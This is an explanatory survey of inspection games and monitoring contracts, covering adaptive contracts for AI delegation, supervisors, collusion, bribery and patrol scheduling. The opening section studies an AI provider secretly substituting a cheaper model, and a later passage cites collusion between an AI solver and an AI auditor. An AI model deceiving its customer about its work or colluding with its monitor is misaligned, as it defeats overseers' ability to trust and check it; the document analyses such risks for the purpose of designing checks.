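A principal often learns something for free before deciding whether to pay for a proper check. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who buys answers from an AI provider and can't see which model wrote them, so the provider can save money by using a cheaper one. The customer sees a rough signal, such as the length of the answer, and can then pay for a more careful evaluation. An *adaptive contract* sets out which signals lead to an evaluation and what the provider earns in each case.

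If the customer can commit to random evaluations and promise payments of any size, there is usually no best contract. A best contract exists only if the customer could do as well without costly evaluations as it would if all evaluations were free. Otherwise, the customer can always improve the contract by evaluating less often and paying more when an evaluation goes well, like the employer with the 800-point bonus.

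Saig and colleagues proved that a best contract exists under either of two restrictions. The first is that an evaluation can never increase the payment, which is close to the rule Ezra and his co-authors adopted. The second is that the customer cannot commit to evaluation probabilities, so a customer who evaluates at random must be indifferent between evaluating and not, as in the basic inspection game. Random evaluations sometimes still save the customer money under either restriction.

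Computing the best adaptive contract is hard in general, even without random evaluations, and so is approximating it within any constant factor. The problem becomes manageable if the provider has only a few models to choose from, or if the evaluation is statistically independent of the first signal and the customer wants the most expensive model.

The researchers tested the idea on existing data about how well OpenAI's models answered 805 questions. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the costly evaluation was a human comparison with a reference answer. They assumed that an answer better than the reference was worth $2 to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer paid 3 cents for a long answer without evaluating it. The customer had short answers evaluated and paid 47 cents for each one the human judge preferred to the reference. Short answers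 were worth checking partly because GPT-4o mini, the cheapest model in the test, tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, the most expensive. The customer earned $1.00 per answer, 14% more than with the best contract that did not adapt to the first signal.

In a second exercise, the customer paid for software repairs and could run two tests on the work before deciding whether to run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract called for the extra tests after the work passed both of the first two. When tests were more expensive, it called for them only after the work failed both, presumably because the model the customer wanted rarely failed both. At a still higher cost, the customer did best by skipping the extra tests. Both exercises rely on calculations of how a profit-maximizing provider would respond, and neither involved a real provider.

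## Who makes sure that the inspector inspects?

The contracts in the previous section mostly rely on the principal's promise to make checks that she expects will find nothing. When the time comes, she would rather save the money. Strausz (2005) points out in *Timing of Verification Procedures* that many real employment contracts allow the employer to check on the worker but don't specify how often. An employer who leaves the frequency open needs a contract that gives her a reason to check.

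### Paying more in order to have more to save

In the job that earns the employer 60 points, costs the worker 8 points of effort and costs 5 points to inspect, an employer who can commit to inspecting pays a wage of 8, inspects every day and keeps 47 points. If she instead decides each day whether to inspect, a wage of 8 leaves her with at most 14.5 points. Catching a shirker saves her only the 8-point wage, so she inspects only if the worker shirks at least 62.5% of the time.

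A higher wage saves the employer more when she catches the worker shirking, so less shirking is enough to make inspections worthwhile. With a wage of *w*, the worker shirks with probability 5/*w*. Inspections only break even, so the employer earns what she would earn without them, which is 60(1 − 5/*w*) − *w*. She earns the most when *w* is the square root of 300, or about 17.3 points. The worker then shirks 29% of the time, and the employer inspects 46% of the time and earns 25.4 points. In Strausz's model too, the best wage is the square root of the inspection cost times the output at stake, unless that is below the effort cost or above the most the employer can pay.

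Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studied a principal in the same position, but with an agent who hides a cost instead of an action. Suppose a buyer orders goods from a supplier whose cost is either 1 or 2 points a unit, with equal probability, and only the supplier knows which. An order of *q* units is worth 20 times the square root of *q* to the buyer. If she knew the cost, she would order 100 units from a cheap supplier and 25 from an expensive one, and pay each exactly its cost.

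A low-cost supplier can claim to have high costs, deliver the smaller order and gain 1 point a unit. After delivery, the buyer can pay 10 points for an audit. If the audit exposes a false claim, the supplier receives only its true cost and pays a fine of 20 points.

With a small order of 25 units, catching a liar is worth 45 points to the buyer, 25 in overpayment and 20 in fines. She will audit only if at least 10/45 of the high-cost claims, or 22%, are false. If she raises the small order to 32 units, a catch is worth 52 points and 19% is enough. The seven extra units cost 14 points and are worth about 13, so she gives up less than a point on each small order and gets fewer lies in return. The best contracts under four assumptions are:

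| | Small order | High-cost claims audited | Cheap suppliers who lie | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows the cost | 25 | 0% | 0% | 75 |
| Buyer commits to audits | 22.4 | 53% | 0% | 72.3 |
| Buyer cannot commit | 32 | 62% | 24% | 68.5 |
| No audits possible | 11.1 | 0% | 0% | 66.7 |

A buyer who can commit shrinks the small order, because a smaller order is less tempting to lie about and so needs fewer audits. A buyer who can't commit enlarges it and, because the larger order is more tempting to lie about, audits a larger share of the claims. Khalil proved that both differences hold generally when there are two possible costs. In either case the supplier makes no profit on average from private information, so the buyer's losses come from lies and from an order of the wrong size.

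Some lies always remain, but a larger fine reduces them because the buyer collects it. In *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, an earlier version of this work, Khalil (1991) notes that the buyer goes back from the enlarged order to 25 units if she has to pay before auditing and can recover only the fine. A bigger order then no longer makes catching a lie more valuable.

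The same essays apply the idea to hidden effort. A bad result may be due to shirking or bad luck, and the principal investigates only bad results. Paying more for a bad result increases what she can save by exposing a shirker, which makes her threat to investigate believable. If she values effort highly enough, the best contract may pay more for a bad result than for a good one.

### Hiring someone else to check

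Khalil suggests thinking of such a principal as two people, one who writes the contract and one who later decides whether to check. The first wants more checks than the second will make. A principal can actually split these roles by hiring a supervisor and paying for the violations the supervisor finds.

Suppose the employer again pays the worker 20 points and hires a supervisor, who pays 5 points for each inspection and receives a reward for each shirker caught. The supervisor inspects only if the shirking rate is at least 5 divided by the reward. The inspection rate is still 40%, because that rate makes the worker indifferent between working and shirking.

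| Reward per catch | Shirking | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 25 |
| 50 | 10% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 1% | 37.5 |

A larger reward costs the employer nothing extra, because the supervisor's rewards just cover the cost of inspecting and so average 2 points a day, however large each one is. As the reward grows, the employer's payoff approaches the 38 points that she would earn at this wage if she could commit. She can't get the same result by inspecting herself, because a catch would save her only 20 points.

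Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, reached a similar conclusion about tax audits. In their model, the government can make binding promises only about totals, because the public can't see how it divides its audit budget among taxpayers. If it hands audit policy to a manager and ties the manager's pay to those totals, it can do as well as if it could commit to every detail. It does worse if it promises the same totals but keeps control of audit policy.

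Delegation only helps if the supervisor's contract is harder to break than a promise to inspect. Once the worker believes the supervisor will inspect, the employer would save 2 points a day by quietly canceling the rewards. The manager in Melumad and Mookherjee's model has some protection because the pay depends on figures that everyone can see. The supervisor must also decide case by case whether to inspect, because one who could commit to an inspection rate might let some shirking continue in order to keep earning rewards, like the police with a bounty.

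Large rewards also invite collusion. At 500 points a catch, the worker and the supervisor could agree that the worker will shirk and get caught, and then split the money. Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, used collusion to derive a limit on rewards. He distinguished two benefits of a supervisor. The principal can adjust the supervisor's incentives separately from the agent's, and can credibly promise a wider range of wages. For example, an employer who has promised a bonus for a clean inspection would be tempted to hide the result if only she saw it. Collusion reduces the second benefit, but Strausz found that delegation remains profitable because of the first.

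If a supervisor is rewarded only for catches, some shirking always remains, because a supervisor who never caught anyone would stop inspecting. Mistaken accusations change this. In *Information Structures and the Delegation of Monitoring*, Olivella (1995) found that they make the lack of commitment much worse for an owner who does the monitoring, because workers may then shirk even if monitoring is free. Yet delegation can solve the problem completely only if such mistakes occur, presumably because they give a supervisor something to find when everyone is working. If 2% of inspections wrongly accuse an honest worker, a reward of 250 points per accusation covers the cost of inspecting even when nobody shirks.

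### Testing the inspector

It is easy to motivate a supervisor with pay if he brings proof of each catch, but in many jobs the inspector produces only a report that nobody else can confirm. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays a bonus for reporting no mismatch, he will report none, again without counting. If she pays a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

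In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till herself on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

The same trick works for the supervisor whose inspections cost 5 points. Suppose the employer secretly tells the worker to skip work on one day in twenty. On inspection days, she pays the supervisor only if the report matches what she told the worker to do. A matching report of work earns 5.26 points, and a matching report of shirking earns 100.

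- A supervisor who inspects and tells the truth receives 0.95 × 5.26 + 0.05 × 100 = 10 points on average, and keeps 5 after the cost of the inspection.
- A supervisor who always reports work without looking receives 0.95 × 5.26 = 5 points.
- A supervisor who always reports shirking without looking receives 0.05 × 100 = 5 points.

Slightly higher payments make inspecting strictly better for the supervisor than guessing either way. A supervisor who finds the worker shirking will assume that the employer arranged it and report it. This deters the worker from shirking without permission, because a worker who did so would be reported and lose the wage.

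The employer can't eliminate staged violations, because if the worker always worked, the supervisor could report work every day without looking. The employer can make them rare, but the reward for a correct report of shirking must then be 500 points if they happen one day in a hundred, and 5,000 if they happen one day in a thousand. With large enough rewards, she can therefore approach full compliance but not reach it. She also loses a day's output with each test, although Rahman notes that a harmless signal, such as asking the worker to change the color of his socks, would avoid this.

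Security agencies and businesses already use such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on the screens of baggage inspectors. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Retailers send in mystery shoppers, and people who check images through Amazon's Mechanical Turk sometimes receive an image whose quality is already known.

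Rahman took his title from Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who in 1972 answered the question by making the monitor the owner of the firm. An owner has a stake in the workers' effort, but also gains by reporting that they shirked if this avoids paying their wages. Rahman keeps the two roles apart, which raises the question of who checks the owner. With a second worker, he can make the payments among the monitor and the workers always add up to zero. The owner then neither gains nor loses by lying about the tests, so nobody needs to monitor the owner.

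The scheme's weakness is that the worker knows what the supervisor should report. If the worker tells the supervisor about the secret instruction, both can avoid effort and still get paid. Rahman found payments that give the worker no reason to volunteer the information, but he could not find payments that also stop the supervisor from buying it when there is only one worker.

### Buying the inspector's silence

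A worker caught shirking stands to lose 20 points, so he would pay the supervisor up to 20 to keep quiet. In 1974 Becker and the economist George Stigler proposed paying enforcers so well that they would not risk their jobs for a bribe. If one bribe in ten is discovered, a supervisor will refuse 20 points only if the job is worth at least 200 points more than the next best one. To avoid overpaying, the employer could charge new supervisors an entry fee and return it as a pension to those who stay honest. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* gives the risk of collusion between two AI models, a solver and an auditor, as one reason to set their rewards together.

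The employer can also outbid the bribe, a remedy that follows Jean Tirole's 1986 model of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. If the employer pays the supervisor 20 points for evidence of shirking, the worker can't offer more. But the worker can then agree with the supervisor to shirk and be caught. The pair has 15 points to share, the reward minus the inspection cost, compared with the 12 that the worker earns by working. In this example, no reward per catch prevents both kinds of deal. Below 20 points the pair gains by hiding real violations, and above 17 it gains by staging them. An extra fine on shirkers raises both limits by the same amount, so it doesn't help.

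Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless to a principal who can't commit to audits, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud. Other models are less pessimistic, depending on what the supervisor can do with the evidence and when the deal takes place:

- Kessler (2000), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, showed that collusion need not hurt the principal if supervisors can hide evidence but not forge it, and if the monitoring is precise enough.
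- Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, assumed that nobody can verify the reports and that the pair can strike a deal at any time. The supervisor is then useful only if the principal makes the appointment before the agent acts.
- Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to bribes that the agent pays in advance, in return for the supervisor not looking at all. They found conditions under which a principal can ignore this kind of bribe.

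If some corrupt deals will happen anyway, it matters which side the law punishes. In Spengler's bribery game, harsher penalties for bribers increase the number of completed deals, while harsher penalties for officials reduce it. The game also fits a supervisor who takes bribes to keep quiet about a worker, with the worker as the briber, the supervisor as the official, and an outside auditor as the inspector. On this reading, the supervisor should face the heavier penalty, because it makes the worker doubt that the bribe will buy silence.

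The reversal depends on officials sometimes taking the bribe and doing nothing. Suppose the briber's penalty is 50 points and the official's is 5, with the same bribe, favor and goodwill as in the earlier example. Officials then always deliver, the inspector checks 60% of the time, and 20% of people bribe. Raising the briber's penalty to 60 lowers inspections to 50% and leaves bribery at 20%, as in Tsebelis's game. Raising the official's penalty to 20 instead cuts completed deals from 20% to 14%. If the chance of detection were fixed, severe penalties on both sides would deter bribery, as Johann Graf Lambsdorff and Mathias Nell had recommended in the 2007 model that Spengler adapted.

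An outside auditor may also be corruptible. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considered a chain of guardians who have no ethical motives, each watching the one before, in which any two neighbors can bargain away a punishment. He proved that monitoring is impossible in such a chain unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Leonid Hurwicz had suggested closing the chain into a circle so that the last guardian is also watched, but this gives each guardian some influence over their own monitor. Strulovici's result assumes that every guardian is corruptible, so it doesn't rule out monitoring in a chain with one incorruptible guardian.

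## How should scarce inspections be divided over time and among people?

So far, the inspector could always buy another check at a cost of *k*. But even an honest inspector with a well-designed contract may have only a fixed number of inspections. A treaty may allow a set number of visits a year, or a police force may have two radar machines for a whole province. The inspector then has to choose which days and which people to leave unchecked.

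### Saving visits for later

In the game Dresher studied in 1962, an inspector has *m* visits to use over *n* days. The inspectee can break a treaty once, on any day, and sees each visit as it happens. A violation is worth 1 to the inspectee if the inspector misses it and −1 if the inspector is there that day. Complying throughout is worth 0, and the inspector loses whatever the inspectee gains.

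With no visits left, the inspectee can violate safely and get 1. With a visit left for every remaining day, the inspectee complies and gets 0. In between, let *V*(*n*, *m*) be the inspectee's average payoff with *n* days and *m* visits to go. Whatever happens today, the players then face a shorter version of the same game, unless the inspectee violates:

| Inspectee's payoff | Inspectee waits | Inspectee violates today |
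|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits today** | *V*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | −1 |
| **Inspector stays away** | *V*(*n* − 1, *m*) | 1 |

If the inspector visits today with probability *y*, violating today has an expected payoff of 1 − 2*y*, and waiting has an expected payoff of *yV*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) + (1 − *y*)*V*(*n* − 1, *m*). As in the basic game, the two must be equal in equilibrium. Solving this equation for short games gives the values needed to solve the next longer ones.

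- With two days and one visit, a visit on the first day leaves the inspectee free on the second, which is worth 1. If the inspector saves the visit, the second day is covered and waiting is worth 0. So 1 − 2*y* = *y*. The inspector visits on the first day with probability 1/3, and the game is worth 1/3 to the inspectee.
- With three days and one visit, waiting is worth 1 after a visit on the first day and 1/3 otherwise. So 1 − 2*y* = *y* + (1 − *y*)/3, which makes *y* 1/4 and the value 1/2.

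In the three-day game, the inspector visits on each of the first two days with probability 1/4 and on the third with probability 1/2. The last day gets twice the weight because the inspectee can still comply on it. If the visit comes on the second day, an inspectee who violates that day gets −1, while one who waits until the visit is over gets 1, a difference of 2. If the visit comes on the third day, the inspectee who violates on the second day gets 1, while the one who waits has to comply and gets 0, a difference of 1. For the two to do equally well on average, the third day must be twice as likely as the second.

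Dresher found a formula for any number of days and visits:

*V*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* days out of *n*. For three days and one visit, the formula gives 2/(1 + 3), or 1/2.

To prove Dresher's formula, let *S*(*n*, *m*) be the sum in its denominator. Pascal's rule, that each entry in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, gives *S*(*n*, *m*) = *S*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) + *S*(*n* − 1, *m*). So *S*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*S*(*n*, *m*) lies between 0 and 1, and the inspector can use it as the probability of a visit today. The expected payoff from violating today is then [*S*(*n* − 1, *m*) − *S*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)]/*S*(*n*, *m*). The two sums in the numerator differ only by the term C(*n* − 1, *m*), so this is Dresher's formula. The expected payoff from waiting is [C(*n* − 2, *m* − 1) + C(*n*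 − 2, *m*)]/*S*(*n*, *m*), which is the same by Pascal's rule.

For a period of ten days, the results are:

| Visits | Chance of a visit on day 1 | Inspectee's payoff | Payoff if the inspectee can't see visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 7 | 48% | 0.04 | 0 |

An inspector with three visits for ten days starts with a 26% chance of a visit, not 30%, because the inspector benefits from holding some visits back. The last column applies to inspections that the inspectee cannot observe, such as remote surveillance, which Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish from observable visits. If the inspectee learns nothing from past inspections, the inspector can choose the days at random, and the expected gain from violating is 1 − 2*m*/*n*. Inspecting on half of the days is then enough to remove the gain. When the inspectee can see the visits,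 some gain remains, because the inspector may use up the last visit early.

### Violations that the inspector never learns about

Dresher's solution method assumes that both players know everything that happened before today. But an inspector who didn't inspect yesterday doesn't know whether the inspectee violated. If the inspectee can violate only once, this doesn't matter, because nothing the inspector does after a successful violation changes the outcome. The inspector can therefore act as if the violation hasn't happened yet.

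This reasoning no longer works if the inspectee can violate several times, for example by stealing nuclear material in stages. Von Stengel solved such a game, in which thefts can have different rewards. The theft that completes a bomb, for example, may have the largest. The game ends when the inspector catches a theft, and the penalty is a fixed multiple of the reward at stake. He found that the chance of a visit on each day depends only on the number of days and visits left, so the inspector doesn't need to know how many thefts are still to come or what they are worth.

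Suppose the inspectee in the example with three days and one visit can violate up to twice, for a reward of 1 each time. The probability of a violation on the first day rises from 1/4 to 5/12, and the inspectee's expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The inspector still visits on the first day with probability 1/4. Von Stengel proved that this probability stays the same only if the penalty is proportional to the reward. With a flat fine, the optimal probability of a visit would depend on violations that the inspector can't see. Von Stengel found no intuitive reason for the result beyond the algebra.

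The inspector holds visits back longer when the penalty is heavier. With one visit, *n* days and a penalty of *b* times the reward, the chance of a visit on the first day is 1/(*n* + *b*). If being caught ends the game with no further penalty, *b* is 0 and the visit is equally likely on any day.

Publicly committing to these probabilities in advance doesn't help the inspector in Dresher's game, because the players' interests are exactly opposed. It does help if the inspector is also hurt by catching a violation, for example because a treaty then collapses. Suppose the inspector loses 0.5 from a caught violation and 1 from a missed one. With three days and one visit, the inspector loses 0.8 on average without commitment and 0.5 with it, although the chances of a visit are the same. With commitment, the inspectee complies until the visit is over and then violates, so is never caught. Half of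 the time the visit comes on the last day and there is no violation. The inspectee's expected payoff is 1/2 with or without commitment. Unlike the employer who promises to inspect 40% of the time, this inspector can't get full compliance, because the visits run out.

In some games, saving inspections for later is a mistake. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, consider a firm that has truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one in the river each day. The firm pays a fine of 1 each time an inspector catches it, and the game continues. Legal disposal costs half as much as the fine. If the firm has 20 truckloads and 20 days, and the inspector has one visit, the inspector should use it on the first day with probability 1/2.

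In Dresher's game the inspectee has one violation to make and can wait for a better day, but this firm has a load to get rid of every day. Whether it dumps today or not, tomorrow it has 19 loads and 19 days left, so it only has to compare today's risk of a fine with the cost of legal disposal. The two are equal when the chance of a visit is one half. The single visit costs the firm about 1 on average, while disposing of all 20 loads legally would cost 10, so the firm dumps nearly everything.

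All of these games have a last day and a fixed number of inspections, unlike a continuing relationship in which the inspector can keep paying for more.

### Concentrating on some people

Suppose an inspector can check 20 of 100 people. As in the employer's game, each would gain 8 points from a violation and lose 20 if caught, so a 40% risk of inspection is needed to deter them. If the inspector chooses among all 100 at random, each faces a 20% risk and everyone violates. If the inspector announces that the 20 will be chosen at random from a particular group of 50, those 50 face a 40% risk and comply. The other 50 still violate, so violations fall by half.

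The announced policy requires commitment, because once the 50 comply, the inspector could catch someone with every check by switching to the others.

Concentrating checks on some people helps only if there are too few checks to deter everyone. If people gained 3 points from violating, a 15% risk of inspection would deter them, so 20 random checks would be enough for all 100. Announcing a focus on 50 of them would then leave the other 50 free to violate. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, applied this reasoning to exams, which can cover only part of a subject. He concluded that schools should announce what will be on the test for students who find learning difficult, because otherwise the chance that any given topic comes up may be too small to make studying it worthwhile.

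Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, worked out the best division when people differ in ways the police can't see. Suppose 100 of 200 people would gain 2 points from a violation and the other 100 would gain 8, and the police can make 50 checks. With a penalty of 20, a 10% risk deters the first type and a 40% risk deters everyone. The police could use their checks in three ways:

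| Policy | Violators |
|---|---|
| Check everyone at a rate of 25% | 100 |
| Check 125 people at 40% and ignore the rest | 75 |
| Check 100 people at 40% and the other 100 at 10% | 50 |

Lazear considered only policies that leave the second group unchecked, as in the middle row. In this example, a light check on the second group deters half of that group at very little cost.

The police never need more than two groups, each inspected at a different rate. A curve on a graph can show the share of people who violate (vertical axis) at each inspection rate (horizontal axis). By dividing people between two rates, the police can reach any point on the straight line between two points of the curve. The best policy is the lowest point they can reach with their budget, and a third group can't take them any lower. If each additional check deters fewer people than the one before, no such line runs below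 the curve, and the police should check everyone at the same rate.

The groups can be based on a trait unrelated to who is likely to offend, such as eye color. In an example from Eeckhout and colleagues, half of 100 citizens never commit crimes and the other half do unless they are certain to be caught. If the police check 50 citizens at random, 50 commit crimes. If they instead check only the 50 with brown eyes, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes do. Such a policy may be hard to defend because it treats otherwise identical people differently, and it works only if people can't switch groups.

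### Announced speed checks in Belgium

Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on police records from 2000 to 2003 in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders. The police had two radar machines for five stretches of highway. They announced some checks in newspapers, on the radio and online, naming a stretch and a six-hour window but not the exact place or direction. On one of the two main highways, a driver had about a 24% chance of passing a radar during an announced check and less than 2% at other times.

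Announcements reduced speeding by 5% to 16% on one main highway and by 8% to 19% on the other, depending on the statistical model. On a third, shorter road the reduction was between 2% and 9%. These are modest effects for such a large increase in risk. Without an announcement, between 3% and 5% of drivers were going fast enough for a ticket, and most of them would still have done so if there had been an announcement. They may have cared little about the fine or not heard the announcement.

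The police had enough radar time, but a yearly budget for processing tickets limited how many they could issue. Checking law-abiding drivers used none of this budget. This makes a crackdown more attractive, because closely watched drivers commit fewer offenses, so each check leads to fewer tickets.

If the theory is right, a larger budget should lead to more crackdowns, not more intense ones. Tickets more than doubled between 2000 and 2002. The number of announced checks rose from 66 to 337, while the chance of meeting a radar during one stayed at roughly a quarter. This fits the theory, but it would also fit a police force that repeated a familiar routine more often. We can't tell directly from the data whether the curve has the shape that makes crackdowns optimal, because the police used only two levels of intensity.

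Crackdowns make it easier to estimate what more policing would achieve. If a bigger budget only moves drivers from the lightly checked group to the heavily checked one, its effect can be estimated from the difference in speeding between the groups. Eeckhout and colleagues calculated that 10,000 more tickets would deter about 4,000 speeders and cost $5,670 in processing and drivers' lost time. Using other researchers' estimates of how speed affects fatal accidents, they put the cost per life saved at $6.8 million. Governments commonly value a life at about that much, so the Belgian police may have been close to the best level of enforcement.

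In the model of Eeckhout and colleagues, crackdowns work even though drivers know the risk both during the crackdown and after it. Some criminologists instead explain crackdowns as a bluff that leads people to overestimate the risk after the police have gone.

### When violators crowd one another out

In the examples so far, the inspector wastes checks on honest people. Suppose instead that an authority can see who violates but can punish only 20 people. The risk to each violator then depends on how many others there are. If it takes a 40% risk to deter people, the tipping point is 50 violators. With 30 violators, each faces a 67% risk and would do better to comply, but with 80, each faces only a 25% risk and does better to violate. Universal compliance and universal violation are therefore both stable for the same people and the same capacity to punish.

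Concentrating enforcement on part of the group can move the whole group from one state to the other. The authority announces that it will first punish violators in a chosen group of 50. They comply, so the authority uses none of its capacity to punish and can make the same threat to the other 50. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer described this approach in 2009 and argued that warnings reduce its cost further. The approach requires the authority to see violations without inspecting, which a ticket inspector or a tax office usually cannot do.

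*Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) models an inspector who spreads a limited budget evenly over a large population, in which each person chooses how much crime to commit. The inspector spends more as average crime rises, so each person's risk depends on what everyone else does. Once the budget runs out, further crime no longer increases anybody's risk. Because working out every person's best response would be unmanageable in a large population, Kolokoltsov and Yang solved the game for an infinite population, in which no individual affects the average. They showed that this solution is nearly an equilibrium for a population of *N* people, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*.

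### Checking people with a record

An inspector can also group people by their past inspection results. The economist Winston Harrington proposed such a scheme in 1988 to explain why firms often complied with US environmental rules even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued violators and the expected fines were small compared with the cost of compliance.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give a numerical version. The regulator places each firm in a relaxed group or a strict group:

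| | Relaxed group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| What moves a firm to the other group | an inspection that finds a violation | an inspection that finds compliance (90% of the time) |

Complying costs a firm 200 in each period, and the firm discounts costs by 10% for each period it looks ahead. In the strict group, the average fine for a violation is only 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate and save 50. But complying gives the firm a 45% chance of returning to the relaxed group, where it can violate at an average cost of 10. The firm's expected total cost from now on, after discounting, is 599 in the relaxed group and 877 in the strict group. A 45% chance of saving the difference in the next period is worth about 112 today, more than the extra 50 that complying costs.

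The firm therefore violates in the relaxed group and complies in the strict one. In the long run it is in the strict group 31% of the time, and the regulator inspects it in 29% of periods. If the regulator made the same number of inspections at random and always charged 300, the average fine would be 88 and the firm would never comply. Economists call the extra compliance from using two groups *leverage*. It disappears if returning to the relaxed group is too hard. With a 10% chance of return instead of 90%, complying in the strict group would cost the firm 1,737 in total, while violating would cost only 1,500.

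So the firms in good standing are the ones that break the rules. Similarly, in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2026), an agency that has passed an audit diverts the grants it later receives without an audit.

In 2003 Lana Friesen proposed a variant of the scheme that moves firms into the strict group at random, whatever they have done, and inspects nobody in the relaxed group. This resembles a crackdown that firms can escape by complying, and it needs slightly fewer inspections than the original. Joseph Greenberg had suggested in 1984 adding a third group for habitual offenders, who can never leave it. This can reduce violations dramatically, but if inspections sometimes wrongly accuse honest firms, every firm eventually ends up there. A tax office can also audit a cheat's earlier returns, but an emissions regulator usually can't measure past emissions.

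There is some evidence that regulators behave as Harrington supposed. Cason and Gangadharan cite a 1998 study by Eric Helland, who found that American pulp and paper mills faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters after a violation. This doesn't necessarily support Harrington's explanation of why firms comply. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result may not hold if firms have different compliance costs and the regulator doesn't know them, because the regulator then can't tailor the fines and the chance of return to each firm.

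*Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. Suppose a firm has two plants. At each, complying costs 200 and violating brings an average fine of 150. If the agency treats the plants separately, neither complies, and the firm pays 300 in fines on average. If the agency offers to overlook violations at one plant as long as the other complies, the firm accepts, because it then pays only 200. An outside observer would see a lenient agency and a firm that complies half of the time, as in Harrington's scheme.

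### Learning where to look

Inspectors increasingly use computer analysis of past violations to choose their targets. New York City inspectors looking for illegally divided apartments used to find conditions bad enough to order residents out in 13% of the complaints they followed up. After analysts combined the city's records to predict where the worst cases were, the figure rose to more than 70%.

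A higher rate of catches doesn't mean fewer violations, and the data come only from places that somebody inspected. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies an inspector whose surroundings switch unpredictably between high and low risk. Catching a violation reveals that the risk is high. Finding nothing makes low risk more likely only if the inspector was checking.

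Their most surprising result is that an inspector who uses the data only to decide whether today's check is worthwhile does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data. Suppose the inspector loses 5 points on a day with checks, and 20 points on a day without checks if violations are going on. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of violations is at least 25%. If that chance is 40% on average, an inspector who ignores the data checks every day and loses 5 points a day. An inspector who uses the data checks every day until a run of clean results lowers the estimated chance of violations to 25%, then checks just often enough to keep it there, since it would rise again without checks. But at 25%, the inspector also loses 5 points on average on a day without checks, so the long-run loss is the same.

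The data become valuable when the inspector also checks in order to learn. Such an inspector keeps checking when the estimate is somewhat below 25%, because an early warning of high risk justifies the extra checks. People who know this expect more checks than today's risk alone would warrant, so fewer of them violate. The wish to learn thus partly substitutes for a commitment. This benefit disappears if potential violators see the same data as the inspector, because they can then adjust to the inspector's estimate at every moment.

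### Patrols against an attacker who chooses the target

Airports, ports and transit systems have the same problem as Dresher's inspector, except that their opponent chooses a place instead of a day. Computer scientists model this as a *security game*, in which the defender announces, or lets an observer work out, how likely each target is to be guarded, and the attacker then picks a target.

Suppose one patrol can guard only one of three terminals at a time. A successful attack is worth 12 points to the attacker at terminal A, 6 at B and 3 at C, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing. If the patrol guards each terminal a third of the time, the attacker attacks A and expects 8 points. If it always guards A, the attacker attacks B and gets 6.

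To find the best policy, the defender starts with the most attractive target. Guarding A half of the time brings it down to 6 points, the same as B. The defender then uses the remaining time to reduce both together, until A is guarded two-thirds of the time, B one-third, and each is worth 4 points. Terminal C is worth only 3, so the patrol never goes there. With a second patrol, the defender would continue in the same way and start guarding C once A and B were down to 3 points.

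This method works because the defender needs only one probability for each target. Listing every schedule would be impractical for large problems, since there are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 air marshals on 100 flights. If the defender's losses differ from the attacker's gains, the defender can use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under linear constraints. Ferguson and Melolidakis credit M. U. Thomas and Y. Nisgav with noticing in 1976 that linear programming also solves inspection games with several teams. In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to use it to find the best policy for the defender to commit to. For each target, a linear program finds the defender's best policy among those that would lead the attacker to choose that target. The defender then adopts the best of these.

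Suppose the defender loses 5 points from a successful attack on terminal A and 20 from one on B, while the attacker's gains are as before. The defender's best policy that leads the attacker to A is to guard A two-thirds of the time, which gives an average loss of about 1.7 points. The best policy that leads the attacker to B is to guard B one-third of the time, which gives an average loss of about 13.3. No policy with a single patrol could lead the attacker to C. The defender therefore commits to guarding A two-thirds of the time, and can tip the attacker toward A by guarding it very slightly less.

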